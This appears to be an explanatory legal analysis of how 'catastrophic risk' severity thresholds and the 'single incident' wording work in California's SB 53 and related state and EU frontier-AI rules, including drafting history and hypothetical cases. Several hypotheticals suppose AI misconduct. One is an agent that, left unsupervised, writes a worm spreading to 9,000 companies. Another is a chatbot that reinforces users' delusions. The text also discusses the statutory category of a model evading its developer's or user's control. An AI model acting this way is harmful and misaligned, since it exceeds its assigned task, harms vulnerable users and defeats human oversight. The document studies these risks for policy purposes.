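# Single-incident severity thresholds in catastrophic AI risk laws and developer frameworks

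## What a severity threshold does in a frontier AI law

A severity threshold is the amount of harm, measured in deaths, injuries or money, above which a rule applies to a risk or an event. Lawmakers have long used such thresholds for disasters and industrial accidents. Since 2025 American states have also used them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, the first state law on the subject, requires developers to manage and report on "catastrophic risk". It sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold.

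The words "single incident" determine which deaths and dollar losses count toward a severity threshold. Without those words, a law with the same numbers could cover a quite different set of harms.

### Thresholds on harm, on capability and on compute

Risk managers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the EU AI Act's list of definitions, likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death (0.001 × 1,000 = 1). A regulator may still want to treat the two cases differently, and can do so only by considering probability and severity separately.

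A limit on risk therefore has to specify both a severity and a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Each rule pairs a probability with a harm, defined as a kind of event in aviation and as a death in the nuclear industry.

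Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds and distinguish them from two other kinds of threshold used for AI. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice working help with a biological weapon, that calls for extra safeguards before release. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists and test its capabilities once it does. It can only estimate risk, and Koessler and colleagues regard those estimates as highly unreliable. But risk is what people care about, and compute is a very imperfect proxy for it, while capability is a better one. Koessler and colleagues advised using compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures, with risk thresholds helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds.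 They were wary of relying on risk thresholds directly, partly because a company that faces a hard limit on estimated risk has a reason to produce low estimates.

SB 53 combines compute, capability and severity thresholds. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these large developers chooses its own capability thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must describe how it defines and assesses them, while the legislature set the severity threshold.

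California's law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't give a probability for either word. Its threshold therefore specifies severity but not likelihood, which makes it about half of what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. A developer and the state's lawyers could agree that 51 deaths would meet the severity threshold and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of those deaths is material.

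Koessler and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which scenarios a risk limit covers before anyone can say how much risk is too much. The severity threshold is part of that decision, because it counts only harm from a single incident. A model might be very likely to do a great deal of harm and still pose no catastrophic risk in the statutory sense, because no single incident would cause enough of it.

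Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that contain the compute and revenue figures. The statute does not require a similar review of the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The laws, the European code and the companies' own frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The year before, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required a means of shutting models down and annual outside audits, and would have tied penalties to the cost of computing, according to *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum). SB 53 mostly imposes a duty to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues,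 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and government bodies then check the companies' claims.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

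Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* repeats the 50-person and $1 billion figures and the single-incident requirement. It also requires independent safety audits, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

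The EU AI Act is a much broader law, with a chapter on general-purpose models and extra duties for those that carry "systemic risk". It defines that term without a casualty or dollar figure, but it does set a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

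Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. Signatories estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, sort the results into tiers, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

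Developers' own frameworks predate the duties in all of these laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published such frameworks, based mainly on model capabilities. The California legislature acknowledged the practice in its findings for SB 53 and made it compulsory for large developers, reasoning that voluntary reporting had been uneven.

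Those frameworks already tended to focus on sudden events. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that they concentrate on catastrophes such as the use of a biological weapon and leave out slow effects such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic norms. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts an outcome as catastrophic only if it is "instantaneous or irremediable", so a harm that built up over years and could still be remedied would not qualify, however large it was.

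The first draft by Raman and colleagues, in November 2024, had much the same slant, defining its categories by dangerous capabilities in the hands of malicious users. They widened the scope after holding workshops with outside experts and after a draft of the European code appeared. They had come to think that the most likely "insidious" risks would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains. They offer no measurements to support this judgement, but the change shows that people defining intolerable risk can start from single events and then decide that single events don't cover enough of the risk.

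### What depends on the definition

Almost every duty in SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk". For example, the statute defines the framework that a large developer must publish as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company may cover other dangers too, and some do, but a framework can satisfy the law without addressing small harms to many users.

Assessment and disclosure duties also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Some of the incidents it must report also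 depend on the term. These provisions do not require a company to publish the results of a study on whether its chatbot worsens eating disorders in a small fraction of users.

SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For a large developer, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. If such a company knowingly made the false claim that its chatbot had never made a vulnerable user's condition worse, it might well break consumer protection law, which SB 53 leaves in place. It probably would not break this rule, because the claim is not about catastrophic risk.

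One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide to the statute, thought that punishing false statements about catastrophic risk would encourage companies to say as little about it as possible. The reply was that the law also forces companies to publish frameworks and assessments, so they can't stay silent altogether. That seems right, but the objector had interviews and blog posts in mind, where nothing compels a company to speak. Neither point applies to harms outside the definition, because this part of the law doesn't punish false statements about them or require true ones.

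The definition of catastrophic risk affects both which disclosures and which employees the new whistleblower protections cover. A person must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The person must also be an employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a term whose own definition relies on catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who works on users' wellbeing and finds a small rise in self-harm across millions of accounts could fail to meet either requirement. California's general whistleblower statute still applies to that engineer, but the frontier AI protections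 probably do not.

The definition of catastrophic risk also affects what cities may regulate. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Under that wording, this clause would not override a city ordinance about other harms from the same models.

A severity threshold matters more in a disclosure law than in a law that only bans something. Ziosi and colleagues describe the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. If the duties to assess and disclose cover only catastrophic risk, most of the evidence will be about catastrophic risk, and a legislature that later reconsiders the threshold will have less evidence about the risks below it.

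### A hundred deaths, together or apart

The central distinction is between deaths spread across many separate events and deaths caused by a single event. Suppose one billion people use a model, and each year one in every ten million of them dies who would otherwise have lived, perhaps after following bad medical advice. The model then causes 100 deaths a year, but the victims live in different countries and have no connection with one another, and no single event kills more than one of them. Now suppose an attacker uses another model to help make a chemical weapon and kills 100 people in an afternoon.

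The two tolls are equal. The attack is an event-based harm, and its toll is well above the threshold of 50. The scattered deaths are a cumulative harm, which builds up over many separate events, users or interactions, each of them small. If each death is its own incident, the largest incident in the year has a toll of one. That would still be true if the model caused deaths at a hundred times the rate, or 10,000 a year.

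A limit on the risk to each individual would not cover this case either. Each user's added chance of dying is one in ten million a year, a tenth of the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable, though the comparison is loose because their figure is per plant and this one is per user. The hundred deaths result from a tiny risk to each of an enormous number of people, so only a rule based on the total would cover them.

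There are practical reasons to treat the two cases differently. The attack is known to have happened, and investigators can ask what the model contributed to it. The other hundred deaths are among the millions that occur each year in a population of a billion, and finding them would require comparing death rates with and without the model. Some people might also think the attack is morally worse because of its malice or the terror it spreads. But a developer's lawyer couldn't determine from these differences whether the scattered deaths count. When a statute sets its threshold by the harm from a single incident, can deaths like these ever be added together, and if not, what would a law have to contain to allow it?

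## How California's definition of catastrophic risk works

In California, the answer depends on one long sentence. Section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines catastrophic risk. A risk has to pass six tests to qualify:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
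3. The toll exceeds either 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage or loss.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.
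6. None of three exclusions applies.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the single-incident and conduct tests apply to deaths and injuries or only to property damage.

Short summaries often change the definition. Johnson's CalMatters article about the bill, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, gives the figure as 50 or more people, but the statute requires more than 50. Brookings describes it as more than fifty deaths, which leaves out serious injuries. Under that wording, a chemical release that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would fall short of the threshold, though it would exceed the figure in the statute. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also omits injuries, referring to events causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists the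 kinds of conduct but omits the figures.

### Foreseeable risk and material contribution

The definition describes a risk, so a developer has to apply it before anything has gone wrong. The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", or give a probability for either. New York's law uses the same words, and Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that they give companies flexibility to set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable and concentrate on realistic outcomes. Some limit of this kind is necessary because almost any disaster is imaginable, but the company makes the first judgement and has an interest in the answer.

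The foreseeability requirement does little to exclude cumulative harm, which is, if anything, more foreseeable than a single attack. A company with 200 million users can often predict that a small fraction of them will be harmed in familiar ways, much as an insurer can forecast next year's road deaths better than next year's explosions.

The model's contribution must be material, but it need not be the only or main cause. A terrorist could do most of the work and the model could still contribute materially, for instance by solving the one problem that had stopped the project. The statute does not specify how large the contribution must be. It covers storing models as well as releasing them, so a developer has to consider what might happen if someone stole a model from its servers.

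### Fifty-one people or a billion dollars

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold of more than 50 people. But harm to people and harm to property do not combine. An attack that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither threshold, because each requires "more than" that amount.

Section 22757.11 does not define "serious injury", which matters most for psychological harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but injures too few people in the statutory sense and destroys too little property to meet SB 53's thresholds. The paper treats this as a gap for incidents of "moderate but real severity".

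Ordinary distress surely falls outside the count. Severe psychiatric illness is a harder case because the wording supports arguments both ways. In the text of the act that AGORA archives, the Legislature wrote "bodily injury" when defining reportable incidents and "serious physical injury" when setting the 24-hour deadline for urgent ones, but it left out "bodily" and "physical" when defining catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate and that a psychotic breakdown requiring months in hospital is a serious injury. The opposing lawyer would reply that "serious injury" suggests physical harm because it appears beside "death" in the phrase "death of, or serious injury to".

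The statute defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so the property figure covers buildings and machines, and plausibly also data, software, trade secrets and money in a bank account. Because the definition of catastrophic risk counts "loss of" property as well as damage to it, theft can qualify even if nothing is damaged.

Under a separate provision, section 22757.16, lost share value does not count toward the threshold for catastrophic risk. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million worth of a company's data and the company's market value falls by $5 billion as a result, only the $300 million counts.

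It is less clear whether other economic losses count toward the threshold. Hospital bills, lost wages and a factory's lost sales during a computer outage are not obviously damage to or loss of property. Brookings described the threshold as a billion dollars "in damages", which would ordinarily include such losses, but the statutory wording is probably narrower.

The definition excludes some harms, whatever their size. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants would not count toward either threshold unless the discrimination also caused serious injuries or property loss. The same applies to a model that swung an election or filled public debate with fabricated evidence. The law firm Goodwin's summary similarly contrasts the statute's focus on catastrophic risk with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

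Legislative staff knew about AI harms that the definition leaves out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill written for legislators shortly before the final vote, discusses election deepfakes, chatbots that can out-argue people, and users who form close bonds with flattering AI systems. It borrows three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (such as labour market disruption). The act's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" but not systemic risks. The act's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower still, covering only some of the malicious uses and malfunctions that the committee described.

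### Three kinds of conduct and three exclusions

If the conduct test applies to deaths, even an incident that kills thousands of people meets the definition only if the model does one of three things during it.

The weapons provision covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It applies even if a human is in charge throughout and the model only helps.

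The definition covers a model that helps a person cause mass harm with a nerve agent, but the provision on cyberattacks and crimes applies only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a hacker used a frontier model to shut down a power grid and supervised each step, this provision wouldn't cover the attack, even if hospitals lost power and hundreds of patients died. The provision on evading control wouldn't cover it either, because the model would have done what its user wanted.

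Besides cyberattacks, this provision covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft includes theft by false pretense, or obtaining property by lying. The comparison with a human makes it unnecessary to decide whether a machine can commit a crime, but murder in California requires malice, and it isn't obvious what would count as malice in a model. The provision doesn't list manslaughter or arson. If an unsupervised model carelessly caused a fatal train crash, its developer could argue that a human who did the same would be guilty of manslaughter at most.

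The third kind of conduct, evading the control of the developer or user, requires neither a crime nor expert knowledge. A critic of the bill, writing in *More on SB 53*, complained that "loss of control" and "no meaningful human oversight" were vague standards that employees could use to win quick court orders against being fired. The vagueness also makes it harder for a developer to decide which risks to assess. For example, if a person approves an agent's plan in the morning and reads its log in the evening, a court might not consider that oversight meaningful.

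The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces the short list to advice from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. According to the committee, each kind of conduct on the list reflects a capability that previously required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine could direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making one.

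This is a good reason to include weapons and cyberattacks. It doesn't really explain the provision on evading control, where the danger isn't that a novice gains an expert's skill, and it doesn't justify leaving out everything else. Keeping a lonely person company requires no expertise, but no earlier technology could do it for 100 million people at once. A chatbot that does so also poses a marginal risk because of its scale.

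The statute then excludes three sources of risk:

- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public could already find, "in a substantially similar form", somewhere other than in a foundation model's output. A developer can point to a textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot.
- **The federal government.** Risks from its lawful activity do not count. A military use of a model would qualify for this exclusion only if it was lawful.
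- **Other software.** Harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

The public-information exclusion could matter a great deal for biological weapons, since much of the relevant science is in journals. But the exclusion covers "information", while the conduct provision covers "assistance". If a model spent two weeks advising someone on why a particular batch kept failing, the developer would struggle to show that this advice was publicly available, even if the protocol itself had been published.

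### Does "a single incident" apply to deaths?

The sentence has a grammatical ambiguity with large consequences. The statute refers to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", then to a billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident", and then to what the model does in that incident. No comma separates "property" from "arising". In outline, the words could group in either of two ways:

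- [casualties **or** property damage] arising from a single incident involving a model doing one of three things
- [casualties] **or** [property damage arising from a single incident involving a model doing one of three things]

On the second grouping, the single-incident condition doesn't apply to casualties. Neither does the list of conduct, because it describes the incident. Any foreseeable and material risk of contributing to 51 deaths or serious injuries would therefore qualify, regardless of how or over what period they occurred, unless an exclusion applied. The scattered deaths from bad medical advice in the earlier example could then count together.

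Under the last-antecedent rule, courts read a qualifying phrase as applying only to the words immediately before it, which favours this broader result. California's leading example is *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), in which a sheriff's department moved a deputy to a lower-paid post and refused him an appeal. State law allowed appeals against "punitive action", and defined this with a list that included demotion, reduction in salary and "transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that "for purposes of punishment" applied to the whole list, so a demotion for poor performance did not count. Chief Justice Bird, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the argument and held that the phrase applied only to "transfer". She noted that a comma before the phrase would have been evidence for the county's reading, but there was no comma.

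SB 53 has no comma in the equivalent place. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, a column on California's legislative practice, advises drafters to avoid ambiguity by reordering the list, putting the qualifier first or repeating it. It predicts that the last-antecedent rule will most likely prevail if they don't. The drafters of SB 53 did not use the phrase "a single incident that causes" to introduce both kinds of harm, though they could have.

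The competing rule is the series-qualifier canon, under which a phrase at the end of a list applies to every item. According to *Series-Qualifier Canon of Construction Determines the Effect of a Clause*, a federal appeals court used it in a 2024 insurance dispute and held that a limiting phrase after a list of professional services restricted all of them. The Ninth Circuit (2026), in a case under Hawaii law, noted that the canon requires "a straightforward, parallel construction". SB 53's construction is roughly parallel. Each side of the "or" has a kind of harm and a number, but the number comes after the harm for casualties and before it for property.

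Neither rule is decisive. In *Yahoo Inc. v. Nat. Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (Jenkins, 2022), California's highest court considered an insurance policy covering "publication, in any manner, of material that violates a person's right of privacy". Yahoo had sent unsolicited text messages that revealed nothing private but allegedly intruded on the people who received them. The policy might cover Yahoo if the final clause described the whole act of publication, but not if it described only the "material". The court found that the last-antecedent rule could not settle the matter, because "material" and the longer phrase "publication, in any manner, of material" both came immediately before the clause.

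SB 53 has a similar difficulty, although its two alternatives look more like the lists to which Jenkins thought the rule applied most readily. The phrase "arising from a single incident" comes right after "property", but it must describe the damage, because property does not arise from incidents. Even a reader who applies the rule strictly therefore has to look past the nearest noun, and then needs a reason to apply the phrase only to the property damage and not also to the casualties.

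Bird's opinion recognised two exceptions to the rule, and SB 53 fits both quite well. The first applies when a phrase suits the earlier items as naturally as the last, and deaths arise from an incident as readily as property damage does. The second applies when the sense of the whole act requires a wider reading. The Legislature's findings emphasise hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which correspond closely to the conduct list. If the list governed only property damage, it would not apply to deaths from a biological attack.

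The list's inclusion of murder and assault is perhaps the best evidence that the conduct test applies to more than property damage. Bird relied on the principle that courts should avoid readings that leave statutory words without effect. If the conduct test applied only to property damage, "murder" would matter only when an unsupervised model committed a murder that also destroyed more than $1 billion of property, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

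When a statute is ambiguous, California courts also consider its history, purpose and public policy, as an article in the Daily Journal explains. The committee's analysis lists the casualty and property figures in separate bullet points and adds beneath both, "Such harm must arise from a single incident", so the condition clearly covers both. The Senate's floor analysis likewise describes both kinds of harm as the results of "events". Neither analysis supports applying the condition only to property, though both are imperfect guides. They misstate the casualty figure by leaving out serious injuries, and the committee's bullet points refer to "rights in money or property", which is not the enacted wording.

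Commentators differ, apparently without noticing, on whether "in a single incident" applies to both casualties and property damage. Goodwin's summary puts a comma before the phrase, so that it covers both. The Cybersecurity Law Report, describing New York's identical wording, gives the casualty figure in one sentence and applies the single-incident condition and the list of conduct to property damage in the next. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* keeps the statute's ambiguous word order. None of the three includes an argument for either reading, so the Cybersecurity Law Report's version may be an accident of paraphrase.

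Someone arguing for the broader reading could cite section 5 of the act, which requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The same ambiguity affects whistleblowers, because the act repeats the definition in the Labor Code with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". A court that applied the single-incident requirement only to property damage would probably do so in both places, which would protect some employees who reported injuries from separate incidents.

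Still, the case for applying the single-incident and conduct tests to both kinds of harm is considerably stronger. The grammar permits this reading, the history supports it, and the word "murder" makes little sense without it. The four cases below use this reading.

### Four invented cases

Each case is an outcome that a developer might consider before releasing a model.

The following hypothetical pathogen release meets California's definition of catastrophic risk. A man with no laboratory training spends two months asking a frontier model why his cultures keep failing. Its advice allows him to produce a dangerous pathogen, which he releases in a railway station. Over six weeks, 60 people die and 340 become seriously ill. Deaths and serious injuries total 400 if serious illness counts as injury, but the deaths alone are enough to meet the threshold. The infections are spread over weeks but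 count as a single incident because they come from one release. The model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the public-information exclusion probably does not apply because nobody had published advice about his particular mistakes.

In one hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to probe one company's network and then stops paying attention. The agent writes a worm that spreads to 9,000 other companies and destroys data worth $1.4 billion. Data is intangible property, and the statute's list of conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the average loss is only about $156,000 per company, so the case meets the definition only if the worm counts as one incident with 9,000 victims. That reading seems natural, but the statute does not define "incident". The argument for including the case is also weaker if much of the $1.4 billion is lost business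 instead of lost data.

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write messages and imitate relatives' voices, and in a year it steals $1.2 billion from 300,000 people, an average of $4,000 each. This would not meet the definition, even though stolen money is lost property and the total exceeds $1 billion. If each fraud is a separate incident, the largest is far below the threshold. Even if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident, the provision on unsupervised crimes would not apply because the gang directed the model.

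**A chatbot that worsens delusions.** Suppose that, over a year, a chatbot encourages the false beliefs of 300 users who are already unwell. Twelve kill themselves and 70 others seriously injure themselves, for a total of 82 people. The other 218 suffer distress that may not count. The developer would dispute whether its model materially contributed, since some of these people might have come to harm anyway. Even if it did contribute, no single incident harmed more than one person, because the users never met and each deteriorated through separate conversations. The conduct test would also exclude the case. Agreeing with a deluded person is not weapons assistance or a cyberattack, it is hard to fit within the listed crimes, and the model has not evaded anyone's control.

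| Test | Pathogen | Worm | Fraud | Delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Material contribution | Yes | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
| Total harm above a threshold | Yes | Yes, if mostly data | Yes | Yes |
| Single incident | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Listed conduct | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clear of the exclusions | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
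| First test failed | None | None, if one incident | Single incident | Single incident |

Deleting only the words "a single incident" would not bring the fraud or the delusions within the definition, because the conduct list would still exclude them. But if the gang had let the model run the fraud campaign unsupervised, the conduct would be theft by false pretense without human oversight, which is on the list. Whether the definition covered it would then depend on whether the 300,000 frauds were one incident.

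The grammatical ambiguity would change the result in only one of the four cases. If the single-incident and conduct tests applied only to property damage, the 82 deaths and serious injuries from the chatbot would qualify, provided that the risk was foreseeable and material and the model materially contributed. The fraud would still not qualify, because it harmed only property.

### What the yearly review covers

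Section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that it was covered, how simple that judgement would be, and whether outsiders could verify it. It must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

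The department can recommend adjusting the compute and revenue thresholds or, according to the committee's analysis, replacing them with criteria based on what models can do. The Legislature has to pass any change. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered this process tolerable in California, where legislators pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, but a poor model for Congress, where an update can take years.

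"Catastrophic risk" is not among the three definitions. The department must consider the thresholds that other governments and standards bodies use for managing catastrophic risk, but only to help it decide which models and developers to cover. The Legislature can still amend the definition of catastrophic risk on its own initiative.

The $1 billion property threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so it will slowly become easier to reach without any review of the definition, while the casualty threshold stays the same. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after a decade.

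## How the wording changed in California, New York and Congress

California's definition of catastrophic risk took two bills and about nineteen months of redrafting. Earlier versions allowed some separate events to count together. New York's original bill had no single-incident condition.

| Version | People | Money | Unit of counting | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, introduced February 2024 | "Mass casualties" (weapons only) | At least $500 million | One incident or "multiple related incidents" (cyberattacks only) | Weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crimes; threats of comparable severity |
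| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | One cyberattack or a "series of cyberattacks"; otherwise unstated | Weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; grave harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Expert help with weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; certain crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
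| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "A single incident" | Expert help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and four unsupervised crimes; evading control |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Unstated | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | As enacted SB 53 | As enacted SB 53 | As enacted SB 53 | As enacted SB 53 |

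SB 53 and the RAISE Act broadened the definition by cutting the casualty figure by about half, but narrowed it by requiring the casualties to come from a single incident. Suppose one model contributes to 70 deaths in a chemical attack, and another causes 120 deaths, one at a time, through crimes it commits without human supervision. New York's original bill would have covered only the second case, whereas the amended act covers only the chemical attack.

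### SB 1047: related incidents and comparable harms

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's first version defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable any of four kinds of harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. One was at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, "via a single incident or multiple related incidents".

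That phrase is an aggregation rule, which determines when separate events are added together. If an attacker broke into ten power companies over a month and did $60 million of damage to each, no single attack would reach $500 million, but the total of $600 million would, provided the attacks were related. The bill didn't explain what made incidents related. Attacks by the same person would presumably have counted, but attacks by unconnected people exploiting the same software flaw might not have.

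The bill used the phrase "multiple related incidents" only for cyberattacks. For weapons, it required "mass casualties" and gave no number. For crimes that a model committed autonomously, it required $500 million of damage but did not mention incidents. A lawyer could have argued that the damage from many separate crimes should be added together, since nothing in the text forbade it. The opposing lawyer would have replied that the drafters had included the phrase for cyberattacks and so must have left it out here on purpose.

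The final text, from August 2024, called these harms "critical harms". It replaced the reference to related incidents with "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" and expanded the cyberattack and crime categories to cover mass casualties as well as monetary damage. It also kept the first draft's catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to those listed.

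The catch-all came closer than any other provision in the California drafts to covering cumulative harm of an unlisted kind. Ten thousand scattered deaths a year from bad medical advice are surely as severe as a $500 million cyberattack. A court might still have excluded them, because judges often limit general words at the end of a list to things similar to the specific items before them, and a slow rise in mortality does not much resemble a nerve agent or an attack on a power grid. The drafters may have wanted room for dangers they could not yet describe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill concerned models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist".

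In his veto message, which the committee's July 2025 analysis quotes at length, Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to how the bill counted harm, so his veto does not explain why the catch-all disappeared from the next bill.

SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so developers had good reason to fear an open-ended definition. A vague or broad definition causes fewer problems in a disclosure law such as SB 53, because a developer unsure whether a risk qualifies can describe it and release the model anyway. Legislators could therefore have kept a broad definition when they softened the duties, but they narrowed the definition too.

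### SB 53: "scheme, or course of conduct"

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added whistleblower protections at the end of February. He rewrote the bill on 8 July, after the governor's expert group published its final report. The new text replaced the term "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk" and counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability".

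"Scheme" and "course of conduct" are familiar terms in American law for treating many acts as one. A swindler who sends false invoices to 10,000 companies carries out one scheme, even though the companies lose money separately and at different times. The July text would therefore have made a considerable difference in the hypothetical fraud in which a gang used a frontier model to steal $1.2 billion from 300,000 people. The losses would almost certainly have counted together because the gang had one plan.

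The fraud would also have been more likely to meet the July version's conduct test. That version's list of dangerous capabilities included theft by deception "with limited human intervention", whereas the enacted text requires the model to act with no meaningful human oversight. A gang that chose the targets and left the conversations to the model might have intervened little enough to meet the July standard. If the gang had written the scripts and reviewed every message, the fraud probably would not have met even the July standard.

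The July wording would have done much less for the users whose delusions a chatbot made worse. It required a single course of conduct but did not specify whether that had to be the user's, the model's or the developer's, and 300 users who had never met would not have shared one. A lawyer could argue that the developer's decision to keep operating a chatbot with a known flaw was a single course of conduct. But the harm also had to involve a dangerous capability, and the July list of those did not include agreeing with a deluded person either. The 82 deaths and serious injuries would also have fallen short of the July threshold of more than 100 people.

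In their analysis, the committee's staff called the July definition a "high threshold" under which "only the most dire situations are captured".

Business groups disagreed. The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade organisations objected that the definition was "contradictory" because it listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The charge of contradiction is weak, because the word "or" made these alternatives, and a statute can cover both a single event and a series. The complaint about scope is fairer, since a scheme can include any number of incidents. But "vastly" seems too strong, because every scheme also had to involve one of four dangerous capabilities and harm more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

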